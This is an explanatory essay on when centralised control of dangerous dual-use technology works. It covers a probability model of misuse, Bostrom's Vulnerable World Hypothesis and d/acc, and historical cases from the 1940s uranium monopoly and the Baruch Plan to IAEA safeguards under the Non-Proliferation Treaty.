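# Centralised and distributed control of dangerous technology: when top-down regimes work and when they fail

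## Two ways to control a dangerous technology, and three conditions for central control

Under centralised control of a technology, one authority, or a few acting together, decides who may have the technology and enforces that decision. For example, a state agency tests applicants for driving licences and issues them, and the police stop people who drive without one. Under distributed control, no single authority decides who has access, and many independent parties limit the harm through their own defences, rules, liability and mutual checking. Societies largely deal with burglary this way. Anyone can buy a crowbar, but households fit locks, insurers charge more where the locks are poor, and neighbours watch the street. Most real arrangements mix the two kinds of control.

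Crowbars, nuclear reactors, gene-editing methods and fast computers are all dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and harmful uses. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought it impossible to "separate the lions from the lambs" among new techniques. Because banning a dual-use technology would also remove its benefits, a government may instead try to prevent proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. Governments usually try to do this at a chokepoint, an input or step that the technology requires and that few suppliers provide.

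Rules about using weapons are much older than attempts to stop their spread. In the twelfth century the Catholic Church tried to ban projectile weapons in wars between Christians, and the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas and bombs dropped from balloons. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Robert Trager (2022) writes that peacetime limits on the spread of weapons became widely accepted with the atomic bomb in 1945, after a few forerunners such as the naval treaties between the world wars.

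### Three conditions

Central control has had mixed results since then. Three conditions plausibly affect whether it works: whether the technology depends on an input that can be controlled, whether the field is well defined and has few players, and whether there is a specific adversary to deny the technology to.

A chokepoint reduces what the authority has to watch. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Inspectors who track that material can leave physics students and machine shops largely alone. This monitoring also intrudes little on privacy, according to the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, because ordinary people have no reason to trade in uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without such a chokepoint, where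 anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. To control the inputs, governments there would have to confiscate everyday items such as window panes.

Biology lies somewhere between these extremes. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann note in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) that people could do hostile work in small laboratories with widely available, general-purpose equipment. They take the survival of the illegal drug trade as a sign of how much current surveillance misses.

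Agreement and attribution are possible when only a few actors hold the technology. They can bargain with one another, and each would lose a privileged position if the technology spread. Trager's proposal for autonomous weapons relies on this incentive. It would authorise a small number of states to develop the weapons, which would give those states a reason to police everyone else. Small numbers also help a victim work out who attacked. As a technology spreads, the list of suspects grows, and a state may retaliate against the wrong party. States without authorisation may see the arrangement as a threat, so Trager would offer them security guarantees.

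Enforcers know whom to deny when they are guarding against a specific adversary. An official who has to keep a machine away from one government can look up the buyer, the buyer's owners and the delivery address, but if the machine must be kept from "anyone dangerous", every buyer is a suspect. Bostrom makes a similar distinction about screening. Background checks on applicants could noticeably cut the risk while only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use a new technology. They do little about what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the scattered people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them, and whom nobody can list in advance. However, a state that knows it is the target has a strong reason to smuggle the technology or build its own.

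All three conditions can lapse as new suppliers appear, more actors enter the field, and the adversary changes. Trager warns that destroying capabilities and know-how after they have spread may be much harder than stopping the spread, so a condition that holds for only ten years may still matter a good deal if the authority acts during those years.

### The arithmetic of numbers

The simplest argument for keeping a technology in few hands is a piece of probability. Let N actors each have a chance p of misusing the technology in any given year, independently of one another. One actor gets through one year without misuse with probability 1 − p. All N get through T years with probability (1 − p)^(NT), so the chance of at least one misuse is

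1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

This example uses p = 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. With nine actors, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, the exponent over ten years is 90 and the chance of at least one misuse is about 60%. With a thousand actors, the chance is above 99.9% in a single year. For a thousand actors to pose the same ten-year risk as nine, each one's yearly chance of misuse would have to fall to about 0.009%, or roughly one in 11,000.

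*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same formula to technologies that could end a civilisation. It estimates that the chance of a first misuse reaches one half after about 0.7/(Np) years, which is nearly eight years for the nine actors and less than a month for the thousand. To guess at N for biotechnology, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques and found about 180,000 with five or more publications between 2008 and 2015. With that many people, the median wait would be a century only if each person's yearly chance of misuse were about one in 26 million. The count is a crude stand-in, since publishing on genetics is a long way from being able to make and deliver a weapon, but the direction of the result does not depend on the exact figure.

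Some actors are more dangerous than others. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) accounts for this by counting each actor as a number of standard ones, so someone with a 10% yearly chance of misuse counts as about ten actors at 1%. In the extreme case, a single capable actor determined to do harm makes misuse certain, whatever the others do. A regime that removes hundreds of harmless holders but misses that actor achieves very little, which is another reason it matters whether the enforcers know their adversary.

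The near certainty of misuse depends mainly on the assumption that actors' risks are independent. Suppose nobody knows how tempting misuse will prove, and p is equally likely to be 2% for all thousand actors or zero for all of them. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one misuse in a year falls from near certainty to about 50%. Shared circumstances, such as a war or a flaw in common equipment, similarly bunch misuses together, so there are more quiet years and worse bad ones. Actors also respond to each other. Deterrence lowers p, while a first spectacular attack may raise it by giving others the idea.

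Setting N at nine, for the nine nuclear states, can also leave out people within each state who are able to order a launch. Bostrom cites a claim by the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg that the United States delegated launch authority several ranks down for much of the Cold War. The value of p includes accidents and bad judgement as well as malice. Where many well-meaning people can each act alone, the most mistaken of them may decide for all.

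The calculation so far assumes that the central authority poses no risk itself. Let q be the yearly chance that it fails disastrously or abuses its power, and suppose it cuts the number of holders from N to n. The chance of T years without disaster is then (1 − p)^(nT) × (1 − q)^T. The thousand actors from the earlier example, each with p at 0.009%, together produce a misuse in about 9% of years. An authority that leaves only nine of them removes nearly all of that risk, but it reduces the expected harm only if q is below about 9%. If an abuse by the authority would do ten times the damage of an ordinary misuse, the limit drops to around 0.9%. With p at 1%, a thousand holders produce a misuse practically every year, and almost any controller would be an improvement unless its failures were far worse than theirs. People who disagree about central control often disagree about p and q without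 saying so.

### The case for central control

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no one can put a ball back. His Vulnerable World Hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no one can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad.

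Bostrom uses the easy atomic bomb as an example of one kind of vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes easy enough for a few individuals to cause. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the secret. Restricting materials fails when the materials are everywhere, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, since nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many of them it would take to cause a disaster with a given technology. The remaining option is policing good enough to intercept almost every attempt, which at the extreme means continuous surveillance of everyone.

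He describes other vulnerabilities that domestic policing would not address. Powerful states might face strong incentives to strike first, or millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up. For those, he looks to global governance that can bind states.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sets aside most of the drawbacks of his remedy, though he grants that a world government would be a single point of failure. He stresses timing, because institutions of this kind take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

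A more combative version concerns offence-dominant weapons, which are impossible or prohibitively expensive to defend against. A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, argues that a defender must cover every avenue of attack while an attacker needs only one. For example, starting two pandemics at once is cheaper than preparing for several, and a country with excellent missile interceptors can still lose a port to a bomb in a shipping container. On this view, advanced AI makes the problem urgent because it could help people design such weapons and because training a given system gets cheaper as methods improve. The longer a government lets the capability spread, the more intrusive any later enforcement has to be. The post concludes that some central authority must acquire the capability first and keep others from acquiring it. The argument holds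 if there is even one cheap, catastrophic weapon that can't be defended against, but the examples are at best suggestive evidence that one exists.

### The case for distributed control

Following Karl Popper, Peterson and colleagues ask whether there must be a single ruler at all, rather than who should rule, a question they think political philosophy has already abandoned as a mistake. Instead of top-down surveillance, they propose an automatic network of monitors that watch each other as well as everyone else, and that reveal information to people only when it meets criteria agreed in advance. They also think defending against an attack with advanced nanotechnology is far more achievable than preventing anyone from attempting one.

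Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, who worked at the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, give the fullest statement of the single-point-of-failure argument. They accept Bostrom's worry, which they call "small kills all", but object to a world authority as the cure. They argue that some of the individuals in it might be as malicious as the people they police, with much greater reach. The more power the office carries, the harder ambitious people will compete for it, and the less likely it is that all of them mean well. Even decent officials could be extorted. When there are several powers, others can replace one that collapses, but if a world government destroys itself, civilisation may go with it. Trying to create such a government could also provoke the war it was meant to prevent, because rivals would have reason to strike before it was complete.

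In terms of the formula, this is an argument that q is high and that the associated damage may be permanent. A reader made a similar argument in response to the forum post on offence-dominant weapons. The post had suggested that even a few all-powerful rulers would probably keep everyone comfortable, since they could do so easily. The reader replied that people with power also like to dominate, and that ordinary people gained political rights because they could threaten their rulers.

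The Foresight paper acknowledges that its proposed network of defences that watch one another might itself amount to a permanent military takeover. It also says it has no simple answer to the danger that whoever can deploy the network first will strike first.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and choosing ones that do not give more power to a central authority. The name is short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Examples include clean indoor air, cheap virus tests, openly published vaccine recipes and secure software. Buterin argues that defence, decentralisation and acceleration are all needed. Without defence, attack is easy, and eventually somebody takes charge as protector. Centrally directed defence is risky because the central authority may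 itself be the source of the danger; he mentions government-funded research that may have started the Covid-19 pandemic. Holding technology back instead of accelerating it gives up large benefits and rewards whoever cheats.

Buterin links freedom to ease of defence. In an interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he contrasts island powers, which he thinks incline to openness and trade, with the steppe, where the choice was to conquer or be conquered. He offers this broad historical generalisation as an intuition. He also accepts some central control. He counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, though he doubts that such restraint can last for ever. He supports legal liability for harm done with AI, and if that proved too weak, he would accept a temporary worldwide cut in computing power.

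d/acc faces two serious objections. First, Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that safety is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it, and that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make protective technology profitable. Second, defence may be unavailable. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, easy instructions that an ordinary person could follow to cause a catastrophe, and in his later essay he considers "dominant" recipes that no defence could stop. Suppressing the research that leads to these may be the only protection. He thinks recipes for ruin will probably be found if discovery continues under present institutions, but he grants that much depends on which technologies arrive first and what defences are already in place. He suspects that people's views on this tend to follow their training, with physicists and chemists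 readier than economists to believe that such recipes exist.

General arguments seem unlikely to settle that disagreement. The history of actual regimes is firmer evidence, because for each one we can ask which of the three conditions held and for how long, what the regime required in money, officials and surveillance, and how much legitimate use it prevented.

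## The attempt to monopolise uranium ore, 1944 to 1949

In June 1944, more than a year before the first atomic bomb exploded, the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's uranium and thorium. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and a state that has uranium can use it to turn thorium into bomb material. The Trust's chairman, Major General Leslie Groves, also ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. He wanted ore for that programme and wanted to keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. Conditions looked good for central control because a handful of mines produced nearly all the ore, few states had the industry to use it, and the buyers knew which countries they wanted to keep it from.

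Groves began with a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area project. Its staff read tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). American geologists became convinced that usable deposits were rare enough to justify trying to control them all, according to Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in cold war Morocco*. By 1947, the Manhattan Project had moved $37.5 million into an account Groves personally controlled, to hide the spending from Congress.

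The main purchase came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Its best ore was at least 65% uranium oxide, at a time when 0.03% was considered good at most mines. The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak (1944), sent the terms to the American ambassador in London. The Trust would buy ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of oxide. The United States and Britain also got first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until ten years after the contract ended. Belgium could keep some ore for research, but needed American and British consent to use any as a source of energy. The three governments kept the agreement secret.

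The partners soon disagreed about how to share the ore. During the war all of it went to American bombs, although Britain and Canada paid half the Trust's costs. In the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, written in 1946, the British asked for an equal split of all ore received since Japan's surrender.

### Groves's memorandum of December 1945

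On 3 December 1945 Groves reported to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it (Groves, 1945). This figure covers only the output of working mines, though later accounts sometimes give it as a share of all the uranium ore in the world.

The Trust's position was much weaker in lower-grade deposits. Of the large ones that companies could soon work commercially, the British Empire controlled 60%, all in South Africa, and Sweden had the other 40%. Groves also considered large low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost. The Trust's group held only 35% of these, in the United States and India, while Russia and Argentina had the remaining 65%.

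Groves judged that only Russia and possibly Sweden had both the resources and the industry to challenge the Trust's group in the near future. Argentina and Brazil might join them after ten years or more, though he thought that improbable. Prospectors might well find more uranium in China, Manchuria or Portuguese West Africa, but he did not expect those places to become rivals in the foreseeable future. The group's share of thorium, about 65%, was in India and Brazil.

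These judgements were based on the assumption that an atomic energy project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. The Manhattan Project acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide by the end of 1946, so an adversary could reach the threshold with about 1% of that amount. In his eighth point, Groves admitted that there was "no possibility" of complete control over the world's uranium and thorium. In the last two, he warned that his figures were rough and asked that they be kept in the strictest secrecy, even from American citizens, who might try to profit from them.

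Groves thought that Russia's ore would probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but Stalin's government was prepared to disregard them.

### Why the chokepoint failed

Ore accounted for very little of the cost of a bomb. A plutonium bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki required about 24 tonnes of uranium, which was irradiated in reactors to make some 6 kilograms of plutonium. Under a 1943 contract held by the Department of Energy, the government paid about $1.05 a pound for the oxide in Congo ore, so the ore for one such bomb would have cost roughly $65,000. The Manhattan Project spent about $27.6 million on raw materials by the end of 1946. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) puts American spending over the project's last three years at $1.8 billion, so raw materials made up about 1.5% of the spending. If raw materials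 had cost ten times as much, total spending would have risen by only about 14%.

A high price for ore was therefore unlikely to deter a state that badly wanted the bomb, though poor deposits did take more labour and time. Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2% uranium, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). At 1%, producing a tonne of uranium meant mining and processing 100 tonnes of ore, compared with less than 2 tonnes of the best Congo ore.

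The Soviet Union had only 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940, and extracting more from its scattered Central Asian deposits cost ten times as much as extracting any other metal (Mellor 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). The government planned to send 450 students to a uranium mine for the 1943 holidays. Medvedev (2015), in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, calls the plan unrealistic, since the mines had yet to be built and donkeys and camels had to carry the ore along mountain paths. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, wanted 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, including 50 for an experimental reactor. The secret police took over the mines in 1944 and used labour camp prisoners to work them. In spring 1945 the secret police still counted only 430 tons of ore, which would contain less than 9 tons of uranium at the usual Soviet grade.

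At the end of the war, the Soviet Union gained access to large uranium deposits in Czechoslovakia and in its occupation zone in Germany. By July 1949 American analysts put its accumulated stock at 1,325 to 2,150 tons of oxide, according to a State Department note on their estimate. They thought the lower figure was more likely, and even that was more than ten times Groves's 100 tons. Soviet supply was growing by 570 to 850 tons a year, about four-fifths of it from outside the Soviet Union. The analysts expected the deposits in Saxony to run out in about a year, but East Germany went on mining uranium until 1990.

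The Trust could do nothing about these mines, because it relied on contracts with willing sellers and the Soviet army occupied the area. It was also slow to secure the lower-grade ore within its reach. A State Department (1949) paper records that in the summer of 1949 officials were still arranging talks for that November on buying South African uranium. Even friendly governments wanted their own supplies, and France founded an atomic energy commission in October 1945 that soon began prospecting. Ord concludes that low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control in the long run.

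On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan. An American weather plane collected radioactive debris five days later, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Most American officials had expected to keep their monopoly for longer. *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014) describes how Groves consulted the companies that had built the Manhattan Project's plants. An official at DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to copy the plutonium works at Hanford, even with the blueprints. Truman thought they would never manage it.

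Intelligence analysts were less dismissive, but their estimates got worse over time. The CIA told Truman in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves had been too low, yet it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) collects further guesses from a book by the historian Michael Gordin, who found that the Air Force was the only institution to get the date right.

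| Forecaster | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| President of DuPont, June 1945 | At least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, given the basic plans | Houghton |
| Groves, around the end of the war | 20 years | Houghton |
| US intelligence, October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | Steury |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 | Steury |
| CIA, July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest | CIA |
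| An engineer writing in *Look* magazine, 1948 | 1954 | Marginal Revolution |
| US Joint Chiefs of Staff | Mid to late 1950s | Marginal Revolution |

The DuPont president's estimate was close, as the Soviet test followed four years and three months later. The estimate covered only the plant and assumed the Soviets already had the basic plans. Soviet spies had in fact obtained a good deal of information about the American programme.

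Analysts' confidence that the Soviet Union was short of ore made the official forecasts worse. Steury reports that in early 1947 an informant said a chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and no other use could explain such quantities. The shipments implied that the Soviets might be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts, relying on pre-war geological surveys, credited them with only 514 tons of oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. They discounted good evidence because they believed that the Trust and Western export restrictions were working.

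### How much delay the shortage caused

The uranium shortage slowed the Soviet programme. According to Ord, Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. In a later review, the CIA judged that German specialists had probably sped up the production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months in 1946. The two gains may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total, but they suggest that uranium was holding up the schedule.

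The Trust's share of the delay is harder to estimate. Without the Trust, the Soviet Union might have bought Congo ore after the war, or Belgium might have refused to sell anyway. Soviet engineers also had to build reactors, learn to extract plutonium and design a bomb, and more ore would not have sped up all of that work. A delay of about a year seems plausible, and little evidence suggests a much longer one.

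Espionage probably made up for most or all of it. Burr (2009), citing the historian David Holloway, says that intelligence on the American programme saved the Soviets a year or two. Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington, passed on information about the Trust. Buying ore could not prevent leaks of knowledge, and the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown every government the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb works.

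### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to study international control of atomic energy. Groves was a member. The committee's five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection work. They unanimously concluded that a ban on atomic weapons could not provide security if nations kept their own atomic industries and inspection was the only means of enforcement.

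Their main technical reason was that the routes to a power reactor and a bomb are largely the same, so inspectors would have to judge what an operator intended to do with the material at every stage from the mine onwards. Inspectors would need to know as much as the operators to search intelligently for a factory built on unfamiliar principles, and an agency that only did police work would fall behind the science.

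Barnard and colleagues thought the human difficulties were even greater. A single gas-diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank, keep track of scientists and probably students, and see some industrial secrets. Few able people would want such a dreary job. Each inspection would also challenge the host country's good faith, and a nation that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

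The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would carry out all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and hold the stockpiles. It would also own the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. It would be illegal for anyone else to open a uranium mine, so nobody would have to prove a miner's motives any longer. The opening of such a mine would also give other governments enough warning to respond.

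Everything else would stay in national or private hands. Scientists could use radioactive tracers freely and do any research that did not involve explosives. The Authority would license small research reactors and, later, some power reactors, and would lease "denatured" fuel for them, which was mixed with a hard-to-remove substance that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants and the rest to be open to competition. They conceded that better bomb designs might make denatured fuel dangerous, and they wanted the Authority to keep reviewing which activities were safe to leave in national or private hands.

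Like the Trust, the plan relied on uranium as a chokepoint, but it would have given the Authority access to deposits inside the Soviet Union, which could not be bought. The plan also partly addressed the worry about a single point of failure by spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations to preserve a strategic balance. A country that seized those on its own soil would alert the others without gaining all of them. The plan still required every major power to give up control of an industry it considered vital to its security.

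### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added penalties for states that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto those penalties. The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Under Baruch's version, it would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate system of control was working.

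Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then discuss enforcement. The veto would remain. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the negotiations remained deadlocked.

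The American proposal would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm in exchange for a promise it could not check. American actions in the same months did little to build trust. The navy held two atomic tests at Bikini in July, and in August Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain.

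Baruch's position on the veto made agreement harder, but dropping it might not have been enough. Stalin had decided in 1945 to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union also objected to international ownership of its atomic industry. The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 left atomic industry in national hands and relied on inspectors to check that material was not diverted from permitted uses to forbidden ones.

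## Nuclear material and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them. Those states must not help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and they promise to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members give up the right to nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every state has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

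The agency makes little attempt to control ore. Full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into reactor fuel, and by then it passes through far fewer sites.

### Why enriched uranium and plutonium are easier to control than ore

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, and bomb designers want about 90%. To raise the proportion, engineers turn uranium into a gas and spin it in long chains of centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. The other bomb material, plutonium, forms inside any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so extracting the plutonium, known as reprocessing, takes a plant with thick shielding and remote handling.

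Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, a bomb's worth of uranium (25 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 90%) takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 units of work, if the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Six tonnes is a tiny fraction of what the world mines in a year, but a basic centrifuge does at most about one unit of work a year, so a state would have to run more than 5,000 of them for a year. Few firms make the special steels, pumps and power supplies that centrifuges need. Enriching uranium and making plutonium accounted for most of the cost of the first bombs, while the ore cost very little.

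A country can run nuclear power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb*. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to prevent proliferation by supplying fuel to partners that agree not to enrich. Klyman and Piliero's claim that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose is slightly overstated, since some research reactors use highly enriched uranium and France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel.

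Enrichment is the harder case because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. By the formula above, enriching uranium to 5% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. The NPT permits members to enrich, so a state can do most of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking the treaty. Centrifuge plants are also much smaller than the gas-diffusion plants of the 1940s, and Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow.

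Nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to clean up. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can pick out single particles of uranium and measure their enrichment. No comparable method exists for ordinary ore. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA tied undeclared material and activities at three Iranian locations to a nuclear programme that had run until the early 2000s.

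### How safeguards work

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and sending the agency the design of each plant that will handle it. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building, partly to find any route by which material could leave unrecorded. After that, the operator keeps accounts much as a bank does. For each period, inspectors check whether this sum is close enough to zero:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

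At an ordinary power station the sum should come to exactly zero, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases it never does, because some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore also puts numbered seals on containers and valves, and installs cameras wherever material could move. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again.

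The count of ten bombs relies on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, and a skilled designer could use less, as the designers of the Nagasaki bomb did. Safeguards officially aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection, as quoted in a tutorial by NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. For highly enriched uranium, "in time" means within one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

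Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what states declared. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, entitles them to information about mines, research and centrifuge manufacture, and lets them visit places outside the declared plants at short notice. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records that 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force by mid-2025. The protocol affects what inspectors can conclude. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states with protocols. For 61 other states with protocols and 31 without, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

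Safeguards apply to almost every country, so the IAEA has no specific adversary, whereas an export-control office might. It therefore estimates how long each state would take to build a bomb by each technical route. It focuses most on routes that take two years or less and involve plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them.

### The size of the inspectorate

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the agency's regular budget for nuclear verification in 2026 at €171.4 million, or 39% of its operating budget of €436.1 million. Governments kept the total at its 2025 level without adjusting for inflation, although a record amount of material is under safeguards. Some states also make voluntary contributions, which came to €26 million for safeguards in 2022, according to IAEA figures.

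The IAEA reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. The regular budget works out to about €130,000 a year per site. In 2023, according to IAEA statistics, inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field, checked 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras.

According to the IAEA Bulletin (2022), about 275 of the agency's roughly 870 safeguards staff were inspectors regularly deployed around the world. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had expected a single gas-diffusion plant to need more inspectors than that. The comparison somewhat overstates the modern system's efficiency, because cameras and seals now do work that the consultants assigned to people, and because most states under safeguards have little or no nuclear industry. Still, the worldwide regime costs less than many city police forces and hardly affects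 anyone outside the nuclear industry, which is a small burden by the standards of technology control.

### The record since 1963

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Carl Robichaud, who helps run grant-making on nuclear weapons at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the forecast came from a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study listed eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973, with many more to follow as costs fell.

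McNamara's list was only moderately accurate. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India tested one in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and then dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea weren't on the list but did build them. After India's test, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and incentive to build nuclear weapons, and most of them didn't.

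A forecast that turned out too high is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Most analysts of the time assumed that any state able to build a bomb would do so, and they may have overestimated how many wanted one. Kennedy was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and an alarming number helped his case. Better evidence comes from the dozen or so countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s onwards, several of which stopped despite having the money, scientists and reactors.

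### Why so few states built the bomb

Robichaud attributes the result mainly to states' own choices. In his account, the vast majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb, while guarantees, controls and pressure shifted the balance. He calls the early NPT a "white picket fence" because its verification was weak and many important states had not joined.

Denial of material can't explain why Japan and Germany didn't build bombs, because both built large nuclear industries. About two dozen countries keep some ability to make a bomb as a hedge. Denial matters more for states that have to buy their plants abroad. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test alarmed the exporters, who agreed a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only under safeguards, and founded what became the Nuclear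 Suppliers Group. Its 48 member governments now coordinate their export controls, the laws that forbid sending listed goods or knowledge abroad without a licence. In 1976, American pressure also stopped France from selling a reprocessing plant to South Korea. The trade had probably done harm before these restrictions, since the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that civilian nuclear aid made weapons programmes more likely.

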